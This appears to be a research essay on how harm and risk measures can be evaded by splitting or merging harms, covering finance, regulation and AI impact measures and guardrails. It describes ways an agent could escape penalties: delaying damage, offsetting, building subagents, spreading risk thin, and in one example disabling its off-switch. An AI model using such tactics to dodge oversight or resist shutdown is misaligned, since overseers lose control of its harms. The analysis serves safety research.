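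The same pattern appears in cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin rewards miners for contributing computing power, and one person can easily pose as several miners. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, found that rewards proportional to the square of computing power resist splitting but not merging, while rewards proportional to its square root do the opposite. Penalties have the reverse effects, as the table of shapes shows, so a squared penalty resists merging but not splitting.

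Taxes are burdens, like registered harm, so the inequalities keep their original direction here. *Progressive and Merging-proof Taxation* (Ju and Moreno-Ternero, 2009) proves that taxpayers can't gain by merging their incomes exactly when the tax function is superadditive, assuming that taxes are continuous and that the rule assigns the remaining people the same taxes after some pay and leave. Tax rates that rise with income are sufficient for this but not necessary. If a group can instead pool its incomes and redistribute them among several members, only a flat tax rules out a gain, because the group can then split incomes as well as merge them.

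### When the pieces do not add up

The main limit of the result is that it assumes the true harm of the whole equals the sum of the true harms of the pieces. Two doses of a drug may each be harmless but fatal together. A proportional measure applied to each dose alone gives zero, and changing the shape of f can't help, since each dose has a true harm of zero. Someone has to assess the doses together. Adding can also overstate harm. If two poisoners each give the same person a fatal dose, the sum counts two deaths instead of one. Privacy budgets avoid part of this difficulty because mathematicians have proved that the combined loss is no greater than the sum.

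When the quantities people care about aren't additive, there may be no rule that resists both splitting and merging. Bitcoin gives each reward to a single miner at random, so a small miner may wait years for one. Chen and colleagues proved that if miners dislike risk, no rule can resist both tactics while treating miners alike, staying within its budget and paying anything at all. Such miners value a steady income more than a small chance of a large reward with the same average, so they have a reason to pool. Paying each miner a definite share of every reward removes that reason, and the proportional rule then works again.

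Queues raise a similar problem, because a user who splits a job waits for the last piece to finish, not for the sum of the pieces' waits. Serving the shortest jobs first rewards splitting, and serving the longest first rewards merging. *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness* (Moulin, 2008) shows that every fixed way of ordering jobs can be exploited by splitting, merging or both. A lottery that picks which job goes last, with probability proportional to its size, and then repeats the draw for the remaining jobs prevents both, but only if users care solely about their average wait. *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* proves that when the shortest jobs go first, no system of cash transfers can prevent both splitting and merging.

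Whether harms to different people can be added up at all is also a moral question. Beckers and colleagues point out that a sum treats one person's unit of harm as equal to anyone else's. They add that even if this is right, the sum leaves out who is harmed. Two policies might each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, and every measure of the form f(h) would give them the same total. But most people would think worse of a policy whose victims all came from one poor minority than of one whose victims were chosen at random.

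## Splitting harm over time

Anyone who assesses conduct one step at a time has to decide what to compare each step with, which later effects to attribute to it, and how long to keep a running total of the harm. Any of these decisions can lead the assessor to miss harm that arrives in stages. The assessor can compare each step with the victim's already worsened condition, leave out damage that appears after the step that caused it, or restart the total from zero.

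### Baselines that move

Suppose an automated system manages heating and repairs in an apartment building, and a tenant's utility starts at 0.9. Each year the system cuts the service slightly, which lowers her utility by 0.02. The owner resets the default each year to her current utility and tolerates any yearly fall under 0.03. No single cut counts as a harm, so the total harm recorded after 25 years is zero, even though her utility has fallen by 0.5, to 0.4.

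The table applies Beckers and colleagues' formula to each year's cut and adds up the results. The tolerance works like their interval between harm and benefit, with the lower end 0.03 below the default.

| Harm registered over 25 years | Yearly falls under 0.03 tolerated | No tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Default resets every year | 0 | 0.50 |
| Default stays at 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Resetting the default doesn't hide these cuts by itself. If every fall counts, 25 falls of 0.02 add up to 0.5 wherever each of them starts. A tolerance with a fixed default loses only the first 0.03. The harm disappears when the two come together, because every reset then brings a fresh allowance. (Philosophers know a similar case as the self-torturer, who accepts one imperceptible increase in pain after another.)

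With a moving default, old losses also stop counting as harm, even when the tolerance is zero. Suppose that in year 26 the system could restore the original service at no cost and doesn't. Leaving the tenant at 0.4 is a harm of 0.5 measured against 0.9, but no harm measured against her present level. The same goes for the patient in Beckers and colleagues who has grown used to a utility of 0.5 on medication. They let the default move on the grounds that a person with a good enough outcome shouldn't have to gamble on a better one. But the patient would get used to 0.5 just the same if a careless doctor had put her there.

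Habit can also raise the default against which harm is measured. In a variant of the golf-club story, Beckers and colleagues imagine that Batman is a professional golfer who has bought his caddy Robin a set of clubs at the start of every season. Robin can then reasonably expect the clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them. But if expectations follow recent practice, Batman could give a slightly cheaper set each year until he gives nothing, without ever counting as harming Robin.

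### Three baselines for side effects

AI researchers ran into the same choice, mainly between 2017 and 2021, when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Their proposals, called impact measures, subtract a penalty for changing the world from the agent's reward:

reward − β × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state)

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. These measures count changes whether or not anyone suffers from them, so they are a stand-in for harm. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compared three baselines.

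The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This baseline never changes, so slow damage is still counted in full, but the agent is also penalized for changes caused by other people and nature. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

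The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent can collect its reward and then remove the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt to be smashed, which researchers call offsetting.

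*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and can't remove the penalty by undoing its work.

| Baseline | The world it represents | What the agent gains by undoing |
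|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As it was when the agent began | Any change, including other people's |
| Inaction | As it would be if the agent had never acted | Its own effects, including the purpose of its task |
| Stepwise inaction | As it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | Nothing, including damage it ought to repair |

Krakovna and colleagues tested these in small grid worlds, scoring 1 for the desired behavior and 0 for the bad behavior. Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. Penalties using two of the three distance measures scored 0 with the sushi when the baseline was the starting state, and several penalties scored 0 with the vase when the baseline was inaction. In those cases the agent did worse than it had without a penalty. The researchers used the best β they could find for every penalty in every test, so poor tuning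 doesn't explain the failures. The stepwise baseline did well in both tests.

Besides a baseline, an impact measure needs a distance. One obvious choice is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state, but that distance reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. Breaking a hundred vases then costs no more than breaking one. Like any cap on penalties, this rewards merging. Relative reachability, the alternative that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, looks at every state the agent might still bring about:

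(1/n) × Σ max{0, R(b, s) − R(c, s)}

Here n is the number of possible states s, b is the baseline state and c is the current state. R(b, s) measures how easily the agent could get from b to s. It is 1 if b and s are the same state, gets smaller as the number of steps between them grows, and is 0 if the agent can't get from b to s. The penalty is the average loss of reachability. Each additional broken vase puts more states out of reach and increases the penalty.

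### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise baseline is a moving baseline that resets after every action. It has no tolerance, so a steady decline still adds up, as the right-hand column of the tenant's table shows. But it fails when an action's effect comes in a later step.

Suppose the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. When the agent lets go, the vase is intact, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. When the vase breaks, doing nothing at that step wouldn't have saved it, so the baseline contains a broken vase too. Neither comparison detects the breakage, so an agent could do any amount of damage this way, as long as the damage was always delayed.

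The standard fix is to simulate inaction forward. The agent predicts what would happen if it put the vase on the belt and then did nothing more, and compares that with what would happen if it had never put the vase there. The vase breaks only in the first case, so the penalty applies to the action of putting it on the belt.

How well this works depends on how far ahead the simulation runs. The planning agents in *Conservative Agency* looked ahead to the ninth step of episodes that could last 20, so they would miss a vase that broke on the fifteenth. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps but discount each step of delay by a factor γ, so a permanent loss that begins k steps from now counts for γ^k of its size. If γ is 0.99, a loss 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent of its size, so an agent can still shrink the penalty by choosing slower damage.

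Comparing only one step ahead can also miss an action's later effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within its first two steps. Their penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve various goals, and here the only goal is to stay on. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it at once hardly changes its ability to stay on. The penalty for doing so is therefore 1. If the penalty instead compared disabling the switch with being shut down, it would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their usual discount factor γ of 0.996. The version of their agent that compared only one step ahead did disable the switch.

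Simulation doesn't help when inaction is disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the baseline is a crash, spilling coffee doesn't count as a deviation. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), by several of the same researchers, defends such baselines by arguing that they represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, and that an agent doesn't cause what would have happened without it. This is a good defense of a baseline that begins before the agent acts, but it is weaker for the stepwise baseline, because the agent's earlier steps may have put the car on that road.

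The other drawback of the stepwise baseline is that it gives the agent no reason to stop harm it has already set in motion. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With simulation, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming case, in which a self-driving agent accelerates toward its destination while a pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the penalty gives the agent no incentive to brake.

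One proposal was to return to the inaction baseline, which does encourage cleaning up, and to keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it wouldn't undo the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raised three objections in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task might also be large enough to make it ignore the damage. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving rewards after it finishes has a reason to avoid being shut down. They concluded that offsetting was still unsolved.

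A variant discussed under Vika's post restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. It suits tasks with rare rewards, but if rewards were frequent it would work badly against slow harm, because the comparison would leave out all the damage done before the latest reward.

### A penalty with a running total

Alexander Turner's first version of attainable utility preservation, from 2018, dealt with splitting over time more directly than the later versions. Its central idea is that an action has a large impact if it greatly changes what an agent can achieve, whatever the agent wants. Breaking a vase counts as impact because it rules out every goal that needs the vase, and seizing a power plant counts because it makes a great many goals easier.

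To calculate the penalty for an action a, the agent considers a large set of goals, each described by a utility function u. For each one it works out Q, the best score it could expect to achieve on that goal after the rest of its plan has run out, first if it does nothing from now on and then if it does a and nothing more. The penalty is

Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) × |Q(nothing) − Q(a)|

where ℓ(u) is the length of the shortest program that computes u, so simpler goals count for more. The bars make every difference positive, so gaining abilities costs as much as losing them.

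A raw number like this means little on its own, so Turner scaled it by an impact unit, the penalty for some trivial act such as making a single paperclip. The impact unit isn't a cutoff, since an action with half a unit of impact still counts as half. The designer allows the agent N units, and the agent scores each plan by

utility of the plan − (total penalty ÷ (N × impact unit)) − past impacts

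where "past impacts" are the scaled penalties for what it has already done. Doing nothing carries no penalty.

In one of Turner's small examples, an agent that wants a square painted red can knock over a bucket of paint or walk through a one-way door into a closet. It gives equal weight to four goals: the square is painted, it is unpainted, the agent is in the closet, and it is outside. Spilling the paint rules out one of these, so the penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet rules out both painting the square and being outside, so the penalty is 1/2. With an impact unit of 0.5 and N = 1, painting scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and the closet scores 0 − 1 = −1. The agent paints the square and stops.

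Utility in this system lies between 0 and 1, so N acts as a limit on total harm. Once an agent's past and planned impacts exceed N units, any further action scores below zero and doing nothing is better.

Subtracting past impacts is essential because it stops an agent that would otherwise keep repeating a failed action. Suppose that pressing a button is likely to bring a utility of 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.1. An agent that counted only the penalties in its current plan would never plan a long series of presses. But if the presses kept failing, it would press again and again, because each new plan would leave out the penalties for earlier presses.

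Turner also asked whether an agent could lower its penalty by dividing a plan into smaller actions, and showed that it couldn't. The argument uses the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going straight. Suppose a plan changes the agent's ability to achieve some goal from x to z, passing through y on the way. Then

|x − z| ≤ |x − y| + |y − z|

Each step's comparison starts from the state the previous step led to, so there is no gap between steps. An ability that falls from 0.9 to 0.4 adds 0.5 to the penalty whether it falls at once or in 25 stages of 0.02. An ability that falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and then recovers to 0.8 adds 0.1 if this happens in one action and 0.3 if it happens in two. The same holds for every goal, so for a fixed impact unit, splitting a change into smaller steps can only raise the total penalty or leave it the same, even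 though the baseline moves at every step.

An agent can still lower its penalty by merging steps, as the second example shows, because one large action can carry a smaller penalty than the small ones that make it up. Turner later said that finer steps could increase the penalty without limit, and worked on a version in which step size wouldn't matter. For preventing slow harm, penalizing small steps too much is safer than penalizing them too little, but an agent penalized for every harmless back-and-forth may end up doing very little.

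### When the account starts again

Turner divided time into epochs of, for example, a hundred years, and the running total of past impacts resets to zero at the start of each one. The agent can therefore use N units of impact per epoch, or 10N in a thousand years. It could also use N units on the last day of one epoch and another N on the first day of the next. With the same limit and one-day epochs, it could use more than 36,000N in a hundred years.

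Turner recognized that an agent might set up a process whose effects appear only after the epoch ends, and that the penalty captures less of the long-term impact as the end approaches. He proposed an additional check that would heavily penalize any action that didn't help with the agent's actual goal. This might catch such delaying tactics, but it wouldn't catch a plan in which the delayed damage was a by-product of useful work.

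The epoch was hard to remove. Turner expected that over an unlimited horizon the long-term effect of making one paperclip would shrink toward zero, leaving no unit of measurement. A window that always covered the next hundred years seemed to make the agent inconsistent, because it would later judge its plans by a different standard from the one it had used to choose them. A very long epoch is a sensible compromise if the designer expects to retire the agent well before the epoch ends.

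The 2019 version was simpler and had no budget. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus λ times the penalty for that step, scaled by how well it could achieve the various goals by doing nothing. Penalties still add up, but there is no limit on the total. If each step earns 0.1 and loses 0.05 to the penalty, the agent gains by continuing, however much impact it has already had. In one grid world, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent avoid the side effect. But each experiment with this version involved one possible accident within 20 steps, so the results don't show how the penalty handles harm that builds up over thousands of steps.

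An agent might also escape the penalty by building a second agent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* points out that these measures depend on what the first agent can do, so in some cases it can hand the work to a second agent and then do nothing itself. With the stepwise baseline, the first agent's penalty is zero from then on, whatever the second agent does. To prevent this, a measure would have to keep penalizing the first agent for what the second one does later.

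*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. It uses scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller models, in place of the agent's ability to achieve various goals, and penalizes an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious alternative. The system becomes stricter after each bad outcome and more lenient after each good one, which keeps the long-run average rate of bad outcomes at or below a chosen target. This guarantee limits the rate, not the total, so with a target of 1 percent, an agent that takes a million actions may still cause about 10,000 bad outcomes.

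The original work assumed that a reward function specifies a system's goal, which Turner now calls a misconception. In his later view, rewards shape the mechanisms inside a system during training, much like the setting that controls how strongly it learns from each example, and the system doesn't necessarily end up with reward as its goal. The triangle-inequality argument still applies to a program that calculates the penalty for every plan and picks the plan with the best score. But a network trained on rewards that include the penalty may just learn behaviors that kept the penalty low in training, and it won't necessarily keep a running total of the penalty once training ends.

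## Splitting harm into small probabilities

The billing agent's lottery falls below the $10 cutoff because each customer's expected loss is only $1. Without the cutoff, the expected losses add up to the full $1,000,000. Expected value is proportional to probability, so by itself it gives the agent no reason to replace one large risk with many small ones. But some definitions put a cutoff on probability and treat unlikely harms as if they couldn't happen.

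### Weighting probabilities before adding

Beckers and colleagues allow for such a cutoff in the way they handle uncertainty. They use a weighting function w, which replaces a probability p with another number w(p) between 0 and 1. They also divide the possible background facts into contexts. A context settles everything that the causal model takes as given, such as a patient's genes or the state of a car's brakes. The weighted expected harm of an act X is

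Σ w(Pr(u)) × QH(u, X)

where the sum runs over every context u, Pr(u) is the probability of that context, and QH(u, X) is the harm that X does in it, measured against the default utility. If w(p) = p, this is ordinary expected harm.

They introduce the weights with an example about driverless cars. On any trip at the speed limit, the chance of a fatal accident is 1 in a million, and driving at 80 percent of the limit halves it. A safe trip at the speed limit has a utility of 1, a safe but slower trip 0.9, and death −1,000,000. With a default utility of 1, their formula gives these harms:

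| Context | Probability | Harm at the speed limit | Harm at 80 percent of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal accident at either speed | 999,999 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fatal accident only at the speed limit | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1,000,000.9 | 0 |
| Fatal accident at both speeds | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected harm** | | about 0.5 | about 0.1 |
| **Weighted expected harm** | | 0 | 0.1 |

The slower car is better by ordinary expected harm. But in the example most people drive at the speed limit and would rather buy a car that does the same, even after hearing the figures. Beckers and colleagues account for this by setting w(1/2,000,000) = 0 and w(999,999/1,000,000) = 1, which gives the last row of the table.

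This is a plausible description of drivers. People who judge a danger from experience tend to underrate it if they have never seen it happen. Vivid or recent disasters have the opposite effect. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. Beckers and colleagues also use the difference to explain a puzzle by the philosopher Alastair Norcross about deaths, headaches and small risks. They suggest that underweighting a risk may even express a value, because people accept higher risks from activities that are part of normal life.

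In the example, however, the decision-maker is a manufacturer rather than a driver. If a million of its cars each make two trips a day, that is 730 million trips a year. About 730 people a year die if the cars drive at the speed limit and about 365 if they drive slower. If the manufacturer applies the weights to each trip separately, it finds no harm in the 365 extra deaths but still counts in full the 0.1 lost on each slow trip. Beckers and colleagues recognize that policymakers will have to weigh how people treat small risks against how they ought to treat them.

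The billing agent could deliberately use the same weights by replacing one draw per customer at 1 in 25,000 with 80 draws per customer at 1 in 2,000,000 each. About 40 people would still lose $25,000 each, but a rule applied to each draw separately would give every draw a weight of zero.

### A ten-million-sided die

The formula has another problem, which doesn't depend on how many trips or draws there are. It applies w to each context separately, and the number of contexts depends on how much detail the model includes.

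Suppose an act is certain to do someone one unit of harm. If the model has a single context, the weighted expected harm is w(1) × 1 = 1. Now add a die with ten million sides, which a stranger rolls in another country and which affects nothing. The model now has ten million contexts, one for each result, and each has a probability of 1 in 10,000,000. If w gives no weight to a chance of 1 in 2,000,000, it presumably gives none to a smaller chance either. The weighted expected harm is then

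10,000,000 × w(1/10,000,000) × 1 = 0

The harm is as certain as before, but it no longer registers.

A detailed model can have this problem even without a die. Twenty-four independent yes-or-no facts, each with even odds, produce more than 16 million contexts. The driving example avoids the problem because Beckers and colleagues, for simplicity, group everything into three contexts. Their definition has no rule for grouping contexts, so the measured harm depends on a choice the modeler may not notice making.

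Overweighting small probabilities causes the reverse error. If w(p) = √p, the die raises the harm from 1 to about 3,162. Dividing the contexts more finely leaves the result unchanged only if w(p) + w(q) = w(p + q). This is Cauchy's equation again, and since w(1) = 1, its only solution here is w(p) = p. Any other way of weighting contexts one at a time makes the harm depend on how the model divides them.

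Economists had already found this problem in theories of how people choose between gambles. Wakker, Erev and Weber explain that older theories that transformed the probability of each outcome violated stochastic dominance, meaning they could favor a gamble over one that was at least as likely to reach every level of payoff and more likely to reach some. In 1982 John Quiggin solved the problem by applying the transformation to cumulative probabilities instead, an approach known as rank-dependent weighting.

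To use it for harm, list the possible amounts of harm from the largest to the smallest, h₁ > h₂ > … > hₙ. Let Pᵢ be the probability of a harm of at least hᵢ. The weighted harm is then

Σ w(Pᵢ) × (hᵢ − hᵢ₊₁)

with the last term, hₙ₊₁, set to zero. Each further increase in harm counts according to the probability that the harm gets at least that far. In the die example there is only one amount of harm, 1, and the probability of at least that much is 1. The formula gives w(1) × 1 = 1, with or without the die. It would give almost the same answer if each result of the die changed the harm by a tiny amount, since a harm of about 1 would still be certain.

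Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) call the underlying property coalescing, which means that outcomes with the same value can be combined by adding their probabilities. People often fail to do this on their own. In *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, people kept choosing inferior gambles even after training that showed them the same gambles in split and combined forms.

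Rank-dependent weighting removes the effect of the die, but w can still be zero for small probabilities. Suppose a product exposes each of a billion people to an independent 1 in 10 million risk of death, death is the only harm, and w(1/10,000,000) = 0. The expected number of deaths is 100, but the measured harm to each person is zero, so the total is also zero. Beckers and colleagues combine harms to a group in this way, weighting each person's risk and then adding. Their extra penalty for harming one group disproportionately doesn't help, because the measured harm to every group is zero.

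Someone could apply the weights to the total number of deaths instead. At least 70 people will almost certainly die, so most of the harm would then count. Kosonen points out in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* that ignoring small probabilities person by person can lead to a different verdict from ignoring them for a population as a whole. But using the total works here only because the risks are independent. If a single event instead had a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all billion people, the expected number of deaths would still be 100, but the weighted total would be zero.

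### Risks too small to count

Regulators often disregard a risk if its probability is below some limit, such as a one in a million chance of death over a lifetime. They call such a risk *de minimis*, from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, describes such tests as widespread in United States risk regulation.

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that such limits have no place in a theory of rational choice. One proposal for where to set the limit is to ignore a risk if nobody could later establish whether it had caused any harm. Against this they cite an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, killing about five people in a group of 1,000. The cases differ only in how many others in the group would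 have died anyway. If hardly anyone would have, investigators can identify the victims. If ten would have, investigators can see that there were about five extra deaths but can't tell which ones the substance caused. If 100 would have, they can't distinguish the five deaths from random variation.

Setting the limit at a fixed probability doesn't work either. If 10²⁰ people each faced a one in a trillion chance of death, about 100 million of them would die, even though that chance seems negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that any sensible limit must depend on how many people face the risk, which leads to a dilemma about which people to count.

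Suppose a chemical gives each person a one in a million chance of dying, and a rule lets officials ignore such a risk if it affects no more than 10,000 people. A country has 1,000 towns of 10,000 people each. Officials in each town find a 1 percent chance that anyone there will die, and they ignore it, as the rule allows. But across the country, the expected number of deaths is ten, and the chance that at least one person dies is more than 99.99 percent.

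The alternative is to apply the rule to everyone at once. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a regulator considering a new chemical would then have to include everyone it will affect over time, and the effects of other chemicals that people are likely to introduce later. Nobody can work this out, and even if someone could, the rule would no longer save any work, which is one of the main reasons for having it. The chapter *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, from the U.S. National Academies, similarly recommends that a definition of de minimis risk account for multiple sources of risk.

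The objection to applying the rule town by town is convincing. The objection to applying it to everyone is weaker, because the rule could be applied to a group larger than one town but smaller than the whole future of humanity. A national regulator can multiply one in a million by ten million people without predicting which chemicals will be on sale in 2080. That would count the ten deaths, although it would still miss a thousand chemicals that each cause an expected 0.1 deaths. Without a cutoff, each town would record an expected 0.01 deaths, and these figures would add up to ten even if each town did its calculation separately.

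Lundgren and Stefánsson have a separate objection to rules that ignore small risks completely. Suppose a risk analyst compares two playground paints that are alike except that one contains a chemical that very slightly raises the risk of cancer, perhaps only in children with a rare condition. If the increase is below the rule's limit, the rule ranks the paints as equally good. But the safe paint is at least as good whatever happens, and better if a child with the condition visits the playground. Such a rule can also lead people to reject precautions that cost little or nothing.

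Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle as a useful way of handling risk in practice. They observe that the debate has relied largely on theories that define risk by probability, and they also consider theories centered on uncertainty. On a view of the second kind, a low estimate based on poor evidence wouldn't justify ignoring a risk. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, responded by clarifying their dilemma. Their original article had already argued that the dilemma arises at every level of confidence for which a rule sets a limit. Requiring good evidence would protect regulators against some mistaken estimates, but it wouldn't prevent splitting, because the billing agent knows the exact odds of its own draw.

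### Ignoring what would be abnormal

The philosopher Martin Smith also lets people ignore some risks when making decisions, but his test in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* is whether a possibility would be abnormal enough, given the evidence. A possibility is abnormal to the extent that it would need more explanation than its absence. A death on a short drive to the store must have an explanation, such as failed brakes, but no special explanation is needed if ticket 48,211 wins a fair lottery, because one ticket had to win. After setting aside the abnormal possibilities, the person chooses by expected utility.

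This test works against several kinds of splitting. All results of the ten-million-sided die are equally normal, so adding the die doesn't make any context easier to ignore. The billing agent can't hide a theft in a lottery either, however long the odds. In general, "A or B" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. So if a possibility can't be ignored, dividing it into rarer versions leaves at least one that can't be ignored either.

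The same property prevents risks from adding up when they should. Suppose that a fatal crash on any given trip is abnormal enough to ignore. The possibility that one or more of this year's 730 million trips will end in a fatal crash is then no less abnormal than the least abnormal of those crashes. The manufacturer may therefore ignore this possibility too, even though about 730 people will die. Smith could answer that the manufacturer's accident statistics make crashes normal. But an ordinary driver may have read the same statistics, and it would then be hard to explain why the driver may ignore the risk.

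Lundgren and Stefánsson also reject this version of the principle. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), they repeat the objection about the two paints, because the child's condition could be abnormal as well as rare. Smith replies that one could accept that the paints are equivalent for anyone who may properly ignore the condition, or use ordinary expected utility to break ties, which would favor the safe paint. But the tiebreaker applies only to exact ties, so the dangerous paint would still rank higher if it were a cent cheaper.

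Their other objections are that the theory leaves out some risks that are easy to reduce and some that are very severe. Diabetes and an underactive thyroid are abnormal conditions, yet doctors can treat both effectively. High levels of radon gas in building materials are also abnormal, and they are dangerous. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A patient's symptoms need an explanation, so they make the disease less abnormal. High radon levels would be puzzling after a clean test, but someone who knows only that levels are low on average has no reason to find them especially puzzling.

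Smith concedes that someone following the theory can ignore some extreme disasters, and he regards this as an advantage. He imagines someone choosing between two grocery stores. The road to one passes closer to some diplomatic buildings, so driving there adds a minute chance of hitting an envoy's car, ruining urgent negotiations and setting off a nuclear war. The war would be so terrible that its expected harm could outweigh the distance, the prices and everything else that ought to decide the choice. This example is the strongest argument for ignoring some risks, but it involves a far-fetched chain of events whose probability nobody can estimate well. The towns and the driverless cars involve known risks that recur, so the example doesn't justify ignoring those.

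Smith also lets people consider the abnormal possibilities if they wish, so either standard can justify a choice. A cautious person could use this freedom sensibly, but an optimizer could check its plan against both standards and use whichever one permitted it.

### Value at risk

Banks use a risk measure with a similar cutoff. Value at risk at the 95 percent level is the smallest amount for which the chance of a greater loss is at most 5 percent. The rank-dependent formula gives the same number if w is 0 for probabilities up to 5 percent and 1 for higher ones.

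Suppose a bank makes a loan that has a 4 percent chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. The chance of any loss is below 5 percent, so the loan's value at risk at the 95 percent level is zero. A second, independent loan with the same odds also has a value at risk of zero. The chance that neither loan loses money is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92.2 percent, so the chance of losing at least 100 on the pair is about 7.8 percent. The chance of losing 200 is 0.16 percent, so the value at risk of the pair is 100.

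| | Chance of any loss | Expected loss | Value at risk (95 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First loan alone | 4% | 4 | 0 |
| Second loan alone | 4% | 4 | 0 |
| Both together | 7.84% | 8 | 100 |

A bank that gave each loan to a separate trading desk and added up the desks' risk figures could make a thousand such loans and report no risk, even though it would lose 4,000 on average. Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath made this a central objection to value at risk in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). They warned that if regulators based capital requirements on a measure with this flaw, a firm might split into separate companies to reduce the capital it had to hold.

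Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, doesn't have this flaw. For one loan, the worst 5 percent consists of the 4 percent in which it loses 100 and another 1 percent in which it loses nothing, for an average of 80. For two loans on separate desks, the figures add up to 160, while the figure for both loans together is about 103, so separating them no longer hides risk. More generally, a rank-dependent measure resists this kind of splitting only if w is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. A concave w that runs from 0 to 1 gives every probability a weight at least as large as the probability itself, so a rule that ignores small probabilities can't meet this condition.

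Even a single trader can exploit a value-at-risk limit. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro model a trader who maximizes expected utility while limiting the probability of ending up below some level of wealth. The trader insures against moderately bad outcomes but not the worst ones, because money in a crash is the most expensive to secure in advance. The trader pays for this insurance by accepting less wealth in the other outcomes, including the crash.

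For example, suppose a trader has $100 and logarithmic utility, and can buy contracts that each pay $1 in one of three possible futures. The limit allows at most a 5 percent chance that the trader ends up with less than $100.

| Future | Probability | Price of $1 in that future | Wealth without the limit | Wealth with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | $0.25 | $160.00 | $145.45 |
| Poor | 56% | $0.60 | $93.33 | $100.00 |
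| Crash | 4% | $0.15 | $26.67 | $24.24 |

The limit cuts the chance of ending up below $100 from 60 percent to 4 percent, but it increases the loss in a crash from $73.33 to $75.76. The increase is small here, but it is the opposite of what the regulator intended. Basak and Shapiro found that traders under such a limit often take on more risky assets than traders with no limit, and so lose more when losses occur. They proposed limiting the expected size of the losses instead of their probability.

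### A limit on the risk of each action

Some AI researchers have proposed guardrails that check each action before an AI system takes it and block the action if its probability of harm is above a limit. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tested several guardrails in a simple simulation. At each step, an agent chose one of 10 actions. Each action had ten features, each either present or absent, and its average reward was the number of valuable features it had. The agent could see the features but had to work out which ones were valuable from the rewards, which varied randomly.

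If a single reward went above a certain level, the machine exploded, which the researchers counted as a death, and the episode ended. Otherwise an episode lasted up to 25 steps. They designed the simulation to represent cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

The researchers compared the guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several limits. One guardrail estimated the danger by averaging over all the possible hidden lists, weighted by their probability. Another used whichever still-plausible list made the action look most dangerous. For comparison, a third was given the true probability of an explosion, which the others had to estimate.

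With a low enough limit, the cheating guardrail reduced deaths almost to zero. With a limit of 0.1 per action, it allowed many deaths even though it knew every risk exactly. If each of 25 actions carries a risk of 0.1, the probability of at least one explosion is

1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁵ ≈ 0.93

That figure is the maximum the limit allows, since an agent may choose less risky actions. But the arms that gave the highest rewards also caused the explosions, so an agent seeking reward had a reason to choose actions close to the limit.

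Making the estimates more pessimistic didn't solve the problem. At its strictest settings, the pessimistic guardrail blocked nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At its most lenient settings, it considered few possible lists and usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

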